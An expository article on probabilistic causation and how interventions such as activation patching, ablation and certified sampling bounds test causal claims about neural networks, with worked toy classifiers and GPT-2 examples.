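# Probabilistic causation in neural networks and how interventions test causal claims

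## What it means for something to cause a network's prediction

Probabilistic causation is the idea that a cause changes the probability of its effect. Philosophers developed it in the twentieth century to account for claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which is true even though some smokers never develop the disease and some non-smokers do. Researchers who study neural networks now use later theories that grew out of it, particularly the mathematics of interventions, to find out which properties of an input, or which patterns inside a network, cause the output and which merely correlate with it.

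A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray image. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights fixed by training, and passes on intermediate results called activations. The last layer produces raw scores, or logits, and a final step turns these into probabilities. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe this calculation in *The Hydra Effect* for a language model, the type of network behind chatbots. The input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token. No step involves chance, so the same input always gives the same probabilities.

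A network's prediction is the output of a calculation, and its causes need not be causes of the thing predicted. Shadows on a chest scan, for example, are an effect of pneumonia, but they can cause a classifier to output "pneumonia". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, therefore distinguish the true features of an object in the world from the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values are causes of the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) draws the same distinction and adds that a network may ignore the input for some quantity while the quantity itself still influences the prediction through other inputs that the network does use. For example, a patient's age could influence the prediction even if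 the network ignores the age field, provided that older lungs look different on a scan.

### Two small classifiers

Most of the theory is easy to check by hand with a toy classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from two yes-or-no inputs. S is 1 when the scan contains a shadow, and T is 1 when the image carries the tag of the portable scanner, which staff take to the beds of the sickest patients. Tags and shadows therefore tend to occur together, although neither causes the other. In this example, 40% of scans have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a shadow and 10% have only a tag.

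Network A outputs 0.9 if there is a shadow and 0.1 if there is not. Network C outputs 0.1 + 0.8S − 0.1T, so it takes a little off for the tag. (The letters describe the tag's effect, which is absent in A and contrary to the correlation in C.)

| Shadow (S) | Tag (T) | Share of scans | Output of Network A | Output of Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
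| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Raising the probability

The simplest probabilistic theory counts C as a cause of E when E is more likely with C than without it:

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

Here P(E | C) is the probability of E among the cases in which C occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes the advantages of this approach over David Hume's older view that effects invariably follow their causes. Smoking can count as a cause of illness even though some smokers stay healthy. The approach also excludes irrelevant conditions. Salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, but the hex is not a cause because it doesn't change the probability of dissolving.

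The test fails badly for Network A. Half of all scans carry the tag, and four fifths of those have a shadow, so an output of 0.9 has a probability of 0.8 among tagged scans and 0.2 among untagged ones. The average output is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 without the tag and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with it. By the inequality, the tag is a strong cause of the prediction, even though T does not appear in the formula for Network A.

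One problem is that probability-raising is symmetric: if C raises the probability of E, then E also raises the probability of C. The tag is present on 80% of the scans with an output of 0.9 and on 20% of those with an output of 0.1. By the inequality, the output therefore also counts as a cause of the tag, even though the scanner stamped the tag before the network ran.

The more damaging failure comes from common causes, or confounders. In the encyclopedia's example, a drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Storms are therefore more likely after the mercury falls, but holding the mercury up would not prevent one. In the hospital, the common cause is the severity of the illness. It affects the choice of scanner, which determines the tag on the image, and it also produces the shadow on the lung, which causes the network's output.

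### Holding the other causes fixed

Hans Reichenbach, in a posthumous 1956 book, and Patrick Suppes, independently in 1970, proposed equivalent fixes. Both rely on what Reichenbach named screening off. C screens A off from E when P(E | A and C) = P(E | C), that is, when A makes no further difference to the probability of E once C is given. Atmospheric pressure, for example, screens the barometer off from the storm. Under the revised definition, a cause must come before its effect and raise its probability, and no event before or simultaneous with the cause may screen it off from the effect. The tag in Network A no longer counts as a cause. Among scans with a shadow, the output is 0.9 with or without the tag, so the shadow, which is present at the same time as the tag, screens the tag off from the output.

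The restriction to earlier or simultaneous events is needed because a step between cause and effect also screens off the cause from the effect. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a study of the different things people mean by an irrelevant feature, gives the simplest case, in which X sets M and M sets Y. X causes Y, but given M, X carries no further information about Y. Any plain layered network has this structure. The output depends on the input only through the activations of each layer in between, so a complete middle layer screens off every input from the output. An analyst who held that layer fixed while checking the inputs would wrongly conclude that none of them caused the output.

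Reichenbach and Suppes still required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in the population as a whole. This requirement is too strong, because a common cause can hide or reverse a real effect as well as create the appearance of one. Such hiding or reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's own numbers for a medical treatment and 52 patients. The treatment appears to make no difference overall, since half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. But it appears to help both men and women when they are considered separately. About 61% of men recover with treatment and 57% without it, and the figures for women are about 44% and 40%.

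The results are consistent because each overall recovery rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and the weights differ between the treated and untreated groups. Women made up 27 of the 40 treated people but only 5 of the 12 untreated, and they recovered less often than men with or without the treatment. The treated average therefore gives more weight to the women's lower recovery rate. If men and women had been equally likely to receive the treatment, the weights would have matched and the paradox could not have arisen.

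Network C has the same structure with the signs reversed. The tag lowers the output by 0.1 both when there is a shadow, from 0.9 to 0.8, and when there is none, from 0.1 to 0.0. But the average output is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.64 among tagged scans and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 among untagged ones, so someone who only compared the two groups would conclude that the tag raises the prediction by 0.38. An effect can also cancel out in the averages. A network with the output 0.3 + 0.5S − 0.3T would average 0.4 on both tagged and untagged scans, although the tag lowers the output by 0.3 whether or not there is a shadow. A correlation between a feature and the output, whether zero or strong, therefore does not establish whether the feature affects the output.

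Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms raised this difficulty in philosophy at about the same time, and both answered it by comparing cases in which the other causes of the effect are the same. For Cartwright, C causes E if C raises the probability of E in every background context. A context specifies whether each other cause of E is present or absent, leaving out those that C itself brings about, since they are intermediate steps between C and E. Skyrms required only that C raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. Testing one causal claim this way requires already knowing other causal facts, so the theory does not reduce causation to probability. This is a smaller problem for a network, because its wiring shows which quantities feed into which.

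Ellery Eells classified factors by how they change the probability of an effect in each context. A positive cause raises the probability in every context, a negative cause lowers it in every context, and a neutral factor leaves it unchanged in every context. Any other factor is a mixed cause. The tag is neutral in Network A and a negative cause in Network C. Eells also insisted that these classifications are relative to a population, because a factor that is mixed in a varied population may be positive in one part of it.

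John Dupré thought the demand for agreement across contexts too strict. Suppose that a very rare gene made smoking protective for the few people who carry it. Nobody would then withdraw the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré proposed that C causes E if it raises the probability of E on average, in a sample that represents the population fairly:

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not C and B) × P(B)

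where the sum runs over the background contexts B. The important detail is the weight. It is P(B), how common the context is in the whole population, and it is the same on both sides of the inequality. A raw comparison of groups uses P(B | C) on one side and P(B | not C) on the other, which is how Simpson's paradox gets in. A randomised trial compares what Dupré's inequality compares. When a coin decides who receives a treatment, every background condition should be about equally common in both groups.

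The encyclopedia treats the dispute between Eells and Dupré as one about how to use the word "cause", since they agree on which factors are causally relevant. That seems right, but the choice matters to anyone who reports a single number. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, where the inputs are independent coin flips. Switching on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second is off and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second is on. The first input therefore has a large effect in both cases and is a mixed cause in Eells's terms, but Dupré's two sums are equal, so by his standard it is not a cause.

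### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Causal modelling has largely replaced these theories since the 1990s, and its best-known version is the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl introduced a notation for the idea behind the randomised trial. P(Y | X = x) is the observational probability of Y, among cases in which X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the interventional probability of Y, when something from outside sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. Observing the value of X gives evidence about its causes, and therefore about their other effects. Setting the value removes the influence of those causes, so the value is no longer evidence about them. For example, a low barometer reading is normally evidence of low pressure, but not if someone has forced the needle down.

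The do() notation needs a model to operate on. The standard one is the structural causal model, which Galhotra and Halpern (2024) describe in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. Factors outside the model determine its exogenous variables, and equations inside the model determine its endogenous variables, with one equation for each. If no variable influences itself through a loop, a full set of exogenous values, called a context, determines all the endogenous variables. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A probability distribution over contexts makes the model probabilistic, while the equations remain deterministic.

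For the scan classifier, let Z stand for the severity of the illness. Z and some independent noise fix S; Z and some other noise fix T; and S and T fix the output Y. The joint probability of all four is a product with one factor per variable:

P(z) × P(s | z) × P(t | z) × P(y | s, t)

Setting T to 1 strikes out the factor P(t | z) and puts t = 1 in the last one. The rest stays as it was, and in particular shadows stay exactly as common as before, at one scan in two. The average output after the intervention is therefore the output for each value of S, weighted by how common that value is overall:

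E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ Y(s, t) × P(s)

Replacing P(s) with P(s | t) in the formula would give the observational average. Janzing and colleagues derive both formulas for any number of inputs. In this example, the interventional formula is also Dupré's sum, with the shadow as the background context.

| | Average output as the observed tag goes from 0 to 1 | Average output as the tag is set from 0 to 1 |
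|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.26 to 0.74 (+0.48) | 0.50 to 0.50 (0) |
| Network C | 0.26 to 0.64 (+0.38) | 0.50 to 0.40 (−0.10) |

The last column gives the average causal effect of the tag, which is how much setting the tag changes the expected output over this population of scans. The shadow's average causal effect is 0.8 in both networks. The observed difference for the shadow is also 0.8 in Network A, but it is only 0.74 in Network C because scans with a shadow usually carry the tag as well, and the tag lowers their scores.

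Raskutti and colleagues prove that observation and intervention agree, meaning that P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)), if three conditions hold. First, the process that assigns the values of X is independent of how the outcome would respond to each value, as when a coin assigns them. Second, a case that happens to have X = x shows the outcome that setting X to x would have produced. Third, every value of interest has some chance of occurring. The hospital's scans violate the first condition because the severity of the illness influences both the tag and the shadow.

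What the analyst sets also matters. Erasing the tag from the image file changes an input to the network. Sending the patient to a different machine changes the hospital, and might also alter the sharpness of the image and the shadow. Only erasing the tag is do(T = 0) in the sense used here.

### A causal model with known equations

In medicine or economics, scientists have to discover the structural equations, and data alone often cannot determine them. For example, the chain X → Y → Z has the same pattern of dependence and independence as the reversed chain, and as a fork in which Y causes both X and Z. In a neural network, the equations can be read directly from the network itself. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state as a formal proposition that every feedforward network, where information flows only from earlier layers to later ones,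 has a matching structural causal model. The neurons are the variables, and each layer's weights and functions supply the equations. Substituting one layer's equations into the next eliminates the hidden neurons and gives a smaller model that runs directly from inputs to outputs. This is how S and T could appear above with no layers between them and the score.

Authors differ on which variables are exogenous in such a model. McGrath and colleagues treat the input itself as exogenous, which suits experiments on activations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead treat hidden common causes of the inputs as exogenous, so inputs can be correlated without causing one another. In their example, neighbouring pixels resemble each other because the same object produced them, but a person can recolour one patch without changing the next. The assumption that inputs don't cause one another fails when a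 network generates a sequence and each output becomes part of the next input, because earlier inputs then cause later ones.

McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties of causal analysis in neural networks are almost the opposite of the usual ones. The researcher knows the causal model "with complete certainty", down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. But a network has an enormous number of parameters, and only its inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning. Having a known causal model of the network also doesn't imply that the network has learned a causal model of its subject. For example, a classifier that relies entirely on scanner tags still has a structural causal model, in which the tag causes the output.

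*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that in standard multilayer networks, intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. Asking whether a neuron has any influence on the output is therefore rarely useful, because the network's equations already largely answer that question. It is more informative to ask how large the influence is, for which inputs it holds, and whether it runs through something a person can name.

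Even so, an analyst who only collects inputs and outputs is no better off than the economist. Raskutti and colleagues imagine two inputs that are always equal in the data. The formulas Y = X₂ and Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂ then fit every observation equally well, though X₁ affects Y only in the second. Setting X₁ to 2 while holding X₂ at 0 distinguishes them, because the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. Janzing and colleagues use a similar pair of inputs to criticise methods that average a network's output over the cases sharing an observed value. When two binary inputs always match and the function uses only one of them, this average also changes with the unused input. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends the criticism to correlated inputs in general, where conditioning on observed values introduces causal effects that do not exist.

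### Where chance enters a deterministic calculation

In a deterministic network, every activation and the output have definite values for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Probabilities therefore come only from sampling the inputs or the interventions, as Asiaee (2026) explains in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

The inputs are the more familiar source. Every average in the table above is taken over scans from one hospital, where tags and shadows match four times out of five. At a hospital that used both scanners for everybody, the observed difference for Network A would fall to zero, even though the network hadn't changed. The effect of setting the tag would be zero at both hospitals, but it stays the same only because the network's formula is simple. When two inputs interact, as in the coin-flip example, even the interventional average depends on how often each context occurs.

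Interventions can also be random. In one type of experiment that Asiaee describes, the researcher replaces some of a network's internal values with those it computes on another input, choosing both the values to replace and the other input at random. The average result describes the network under mild disturbance if each value has a 10% chance of being replaced, and under much more severe disturbance if the chance is 50%, so these count as different claims.

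When Network A returns 0.9, people interpret that number as a probability, but it is the result of a calculation, not a frequency. Chance is involved if the software then draws an answer at random, as chatbots commonly do when they pick the next token. A structural causal model treats this draw as another exogenous variable, which is how McGrath and colleagues suggest handling networks with built-in noise. If the scan classifier draws its label this way, writing "pneumonia" with the probability the network returns, then the average outputs in the table are also the probabilities of that label, and P(E | C) applies to them literally.

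Suppose instead that the software writes "pneumonia" whenever the output exceeds 0.5. For Network C, setting the tag still lowers the score by 0.1, but no score crosses the threshold, so the effect on the label is zero. Without intervention, the label appears on 80% of tagged scans and 20% of untagged ones. Whether the tag causes Network C's "prediction" therefore depends on whether that word means the score or the label. Planning any experiment includes specifying the exact quantity to be estimated, called the estimand.

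### General claims and single cases

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer" is about a single case and implies that both events happened. Philosophers call causation in a single case actual causation, and an average over a population is not enough to determine whether such a claim is true.

Whether an event raised the probability of an outcome in a particular case also does not settle whether it caused that outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy hits half the time and Billy 90% of the time. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy does not, and he follows the plan nine times in ten. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and Suzy's rock breaks the bottle. Her throw caused the bottle to break even though it lowered the probability of that outcome from 81% to 54.5%,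 by making Billy unlikely to throw. If instead both throw at once and only Suzy hits, Billy's throw raised the probability that the bottle would break from 50% to 95% but had no part in breaking it.

One proposal, by Luke Fenton-Glynn, handles the case of the substitute thrower by holding some of the other variables at their actual values. If Billy's not throwing is held fixed, Suzy's throw raises the probability of breakage from near zero to a half. The proposal also handles the case where Billy misses, but only if the model has separate variables for whether each rock hits, so the verdict depends on how finely the model describes the events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of actual causation is widely thought to capture every intuition about such cases.

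A patient cannot both receive a treatment and go without it, but a researcher can run the same scan through a neural network with and without the tag. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the difference between two such runs the individual causal effect. Network C returns 0.8 for a scan with a shadow and a tag, and 0.9 when the tag is erased, so the tag's effect on that one prediction is exactly −0.1, without any statistical estimation. The two runs cannot settle how to divide responsibility when one component is a backup for another, as Billy was for Suzy. Erasing the component that produced the output may then change nothing. Such cases make it easy to confuse whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause with whether the cause would have been enough to produce it. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency treat these as separate questions.

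## Stating the causal claim and planning the experiment

The claim "the scanner tag lowers the prediction" is too vague to define an experiment. In Network C, the tag lowers the score but not the label, and the size of a similar effect could differ at another hospital. Stating an estimand before the experiment specifies which output and which hospital the claim covers.

The estimand for a causal effect has five parts. The table lists them for the scan classifier and for a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, where a researcher suspects that the activations at one layer cause the refusal.

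| Part | Scan classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The scanner tag | All activations at one layer |
| Values compared | 0 and 1 | The layer's own value and its value on a harmless request |
| Outcome measure | Score | Probability of refusing |
| Population of inputs | Scans from one hospital | Harmful requests from a named test set |
| Distribution of interventions | Every scan gets both values | The harmless request comes at random from a fixed list |

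In symbols, the estimand is

E[Y(x, do(V = v′)) − Y(x, do(V = v))]

where V is the variable, v and v′ are the two values, and the average runs over the inputs x and over any random choice of values. For the tag in Network C it equals −0.10.

The choice of outcome measure can change an experiment's conclusion. Suppose that the chatbot's first token will begin either a refusal or a helpful answer, and that an intervention lowers the logit difference (refusal minus helpful) by 2. If the difference falls from 6 to 4, the probability of refusal drops only from 0.998 to 0.982, and a chatbot that always picks the likelier token still refuses. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27, and the same chatbot complies. The effect in logits is the same in both cases, but the effect on the probability is about thirty times larger in the second.

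The replacement value matters just as much. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token. They then searched GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, for the connections that transmitted the effect of the corruption. Different amounts of noise led to different sets of connections, so the causal claim should state how much noise was used.

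### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not in general support a claim at a higher one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the levels using refusal as an example.

The lowest level is association. A researcher records the activations h at some layer on many prompts, notes whether the model refused (y), and trains a probe, a small model that predicts y from h. If the probe succeeds, then p(y | h) differs from p(y), and the researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents or computes refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other feature that affects both h and y, and that feature would be a confounder inside the network.

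At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

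A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a given prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer supports a claim only about that run.

Joshi and colleagues list three popular methods whose results researchers often describe in terms that belong to a higher level. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Another is the search for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task.

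| Method | Claim researchers want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the network's unique set of concepts | The features are one sparse way to reconstruct the activations |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating this circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

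To find out how common such gaps are, the same researchers rated 186 claims from 50 papers, with a language model doing the initial rating. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could imply a higher level than the method reached. That figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. It falls to 47.0% if cases that rest only on conventional phrasing such as "the circuit" are excluded, and when seven language models repeated the ratings, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in the rating guide and as a claim of association in the checklist at the end. The study is better evidence that the field lacks an agreed vocabulary than that half of its claims are wrong.

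Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list the assumptions that connect a measured effect to the proposed mechanism, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but its coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it cannot establish what the main texts left out.

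### Rerunning the same input

A researcher can rerun a network on the same input, which no doctor can do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues' argument that counterfactual claims are "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision therefore needs closer inspection.

Pearl answers a counterfactual question in three steps. Abduction infers the outside factors that affected the observed case, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction computes the result with those outside factors held fixed. For a patient, abduction is the hardest step because the relevant history and biology are mostly unknown. For a network, the outside factors are the input and any random draws, and the software can save both. Action and prediction then amount to replacing an activation and running the rest of the program. Méloux and colleagues treat a component's effect for a single input as exactly computable.

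Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers must also specify what stays fixed in a counterfactual. This is a good reason to write the estimand carefully. After changing one activation, a researcher can let the later ones respond or hold some of them at their original values. But each version has a definite answer, which the researcher can find by running the network again.

In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". If the replacement covers the whole layer, the answer is certain before the run. A complete middle layer screens off the input from the output, so the model must produce whatever it produces for the Colosseum prompt. The difficulty is that this result doesn't show whether layer 5 encodes location, because the replacement also carries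 over everything else about the Colosseum prompt.

Rerunning the model therefore settles claims about specified activations, but not claims about concepts whose place in the activations is unknown. Suppose a researcher removes a direction labelled "honesty" and the answer changes. The researcher then knows that removing this direction changed this answer. But if the honest texts used to find the direction were also more formal, the result is equally consistent with the direction representing formality. To conclude that the model would have answered differently had it been less honest, the researcher needs separate evidence that the direction corresponds to honesty.

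### Choosing interventions that can decide the question

Even exact measurements are of little use if competing explanations predict the same results. For a scan with both a shadow and a tag, Network C returns 0.8 for the original, 0.9 with the tag erased, 0.0 with the shadow erased and 0.1 with both erased. Another network might return the same first three numbers but 0.5 with both erased. Erasing only one item at a time from this scan cannot distinguish the two networks.

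*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses this problem for experiments that copy activations from one run into another. The internal states that the interventions reach determine which hypotheses the experiment can distinguish, and a researcher can work this out before scoring any outputs. Changing one component at a time can miss interactions between components, for the same reason as in the scan example.

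A more active strategy is to search for interventions that would distinguish between the explanations. The procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with every candidate model that fits the observations. It picks an intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results, tries it on the real system and discards the candidates that were wrong. It stops when no intervention within a set resource limit would distinguish between the remaining candidates.

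The researchers tested the procedure on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differ from shape-based ones. More data of the original kind could not have revealed this. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify how a network would respond to all the permitted edits.

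The certificate holds only if the true model is among the candidate explanations. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were invalid with no outward sign. Running 20 additional random interventions exposed 69% of these. It is therefore worth reserving part of the budget for interventions that the candidates did not suggest.

### How many runs are enough

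A single run can be exact, but an average over a population still has sampling error. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity is a method for bounding that error. The researcher draws inputs and interventions at random from the stated distributions, gives each run a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the average lies within

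√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so a margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. Cutting the margin to a fifth multiplies the runs by 25. The range of the score matters too. The difference between two probabilities can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so a margin of 0.05 on such a difference takes 2,952 pairs of runs.

The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another opportunity to be misled by chance. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted 5% risk of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. The nth run gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and the shares never add up to more than δ. Replacing δ with this share in Hoeffding's formula gives a margin that stays valid however often the researcher checks. At 738 runs the margin is about 0.109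 instead of 0.05, and it does not fall to 0.05 until run 4,172.

Both margins are wider than necessary when the scores hardly vary, because they depend only on the number of runs and the possible range. Setting the tag lowers Network C's score by exactly 0.1 on every scan, yet Hoeffding's formula requires as many runs as it would if the effects varied widely. Asiaee's alternative uses a hypothetical gambler for each possible value m of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each score B multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is the size and direction of the bet and is chosen before the gambler sees the score. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

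Suppose the score is 1 on every run and m = 0.9. At the largest bet Asiaee allows, λ = 0.5, the money grows by 5% per run and passes 20 units on run 62. Asiaee's program, which has to learn how much to bet, took 64 runs to certify an average of at least 0.90 for a network compared with an identical copy of itself. The repeated-look version of Hoeffding's bound took 889 runs.

### Searching for failures without biasing the result

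A researcher who finds a failure naturally wants to try similar interventions. An ordinary average would then exaggerate the failure rate, since the sample contains too many of the difficult cases. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. Let Π be the distribution of interventions in the estimand and q̃ the distribution that concentrates on suspected failures. The researcher samples from a mixture,

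q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

and multiplies each score by Π/q, which is how common the intervention is in the estimand relative to how often the search picks it.

For example, suppose the explanation always fails on a type of intervention that makes up 1% of Π and never fails otherwise. With α = 0.3 and a search that looks only for this type, that type makes up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the sample, which is also the raw failure rate. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.307, so the weighted average is 1%. Because of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so one rare case cannot dominate the estimate.

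Targeted search did not reduce the number of runs needed for certification. In five matched trials of a borderline claim, simple random sampling needed a median of 1,217 runs, against 1,708 for a fixed search rule and 3,800 for a rule that learned from past failures. The learning rule did better at showing that a poor explanation fell short, with a median of 118 runs, but random sampling needed only 88. These results give little reason to use targeted search for estimating an average, though it may still be useful for collecting examples of failure to study.

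### Results for digits and for GPT-2

Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, to test whether smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer still worked like the original. Each test made the same interchange intervention in the original and a smaller network, replacing some of the retained units' values with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. The swap rate is the probability that each unit's value is replaced.

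| How the smaller network kept 256 units | Agreement at swap rate 0.5 | Agreement at swap rate 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90 at rate 0.1: Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90 at rate 0.1: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

At a swap rate of 0.1, a test changes about 26 of the 256 units. At 0.5 it changes about 128 and leaves the network in a mixture of two images. The first of these smaller networks agrees with the original 99% of the time at the lower rate and 69% at the higher rate. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different interventions. None of the smaller networks reached 0.90 at the higher rate. The choice of outcome measure also mattered more at that rate. At swap rates up to 0.2, three ways of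 scoring agreement gave overlapping intervals, but at 0.5 a score based on the predicted digit gave 0.674 and one based on the full set of probabilities gave 0.578, with intervals that did not overlap.

The second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end with "Mary". Asiaee measured the logit difference between the two names, first on the original sentence and then on a corrupted one. Copying the original activations of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) into the corrupted run restored part of the difference. A score of 0 means that copying restored none of the difference, and a score of 1 means that it restored all of it. Values outside this range were cut off at 0 or 1.

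A circuit of 13 heads scored 0.972, and the betting method needed 102 runs to certify a score of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for Hoeffding. But a circuit of only three heads scored 0.964 and needed 110 runs, so a circuit can have a certified high score without most of the heads in the larger one. Asiaee states that the method bounds the error of an estimate and cannot establish that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

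### Screening many components

Researchers often test every component and report the one with the largest effect. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has its own 95% interval, about seven intervals could miss the true value by chance, and the largest measured effects are especially likely to be overestimates. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads and a margin of 0.05, this raises Hoeffding's requirement from 738 to 1,732 runs per head. The increase is moderate because the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

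Asiaee recommends reporting corrected intervals alongside the uncorrected estimates, and names methods that control the proportion of false discoveries as a less wasteful next step. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could make.

### Comparing the result with a random network

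In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions appeared active because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, whose weights were set at random so that it had learned nothing. Across 300 film reviews, some correlations between its activations and the reviews' sentiment passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

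Correcting for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations, but the probe would still succeed, because even random weights pass on information about a review's words, which are related to its sentiment. The right comparison for the probe is therefore its accuracy on a random network, not the accuracy of guessing.

Ablating part of a random network changes its output, which is a real causal effect, but researchers usually want to know whether training produced the effect. To test this, they can run the whole analysis on 20 networks with every weight randomised. If the trained network's result exceeds all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. They can also reset a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or shuffle the labels to test whether the method would find a pattern for any labels.

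### Testing on new prompts

The margin of error covers only the population the inputs came from. If a researcher writes eight sentence templates and fills them with different names, 738 runs can give a precise average for those eight templates, but they are not 738 independent samples of English. A claim about the broader task needs to be tested on new templates. Kadu and colleagues, for example, found that altering one attention head in GPT-2 small hardly changed the effect of another head that it feeds into. They then preregistered their success criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts. The result met the criteria in all eight templates.

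Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found much less stability when they searched for entire circuits. They first computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average. Because each effect is exact, this variation reflects real differences between prompts rather than measurement error. With that much variation, averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the average effect. A popular method that approximates the effects from gradients had a standard deviation larger than the average, so it would need more than four times as many prompts for the same precision.

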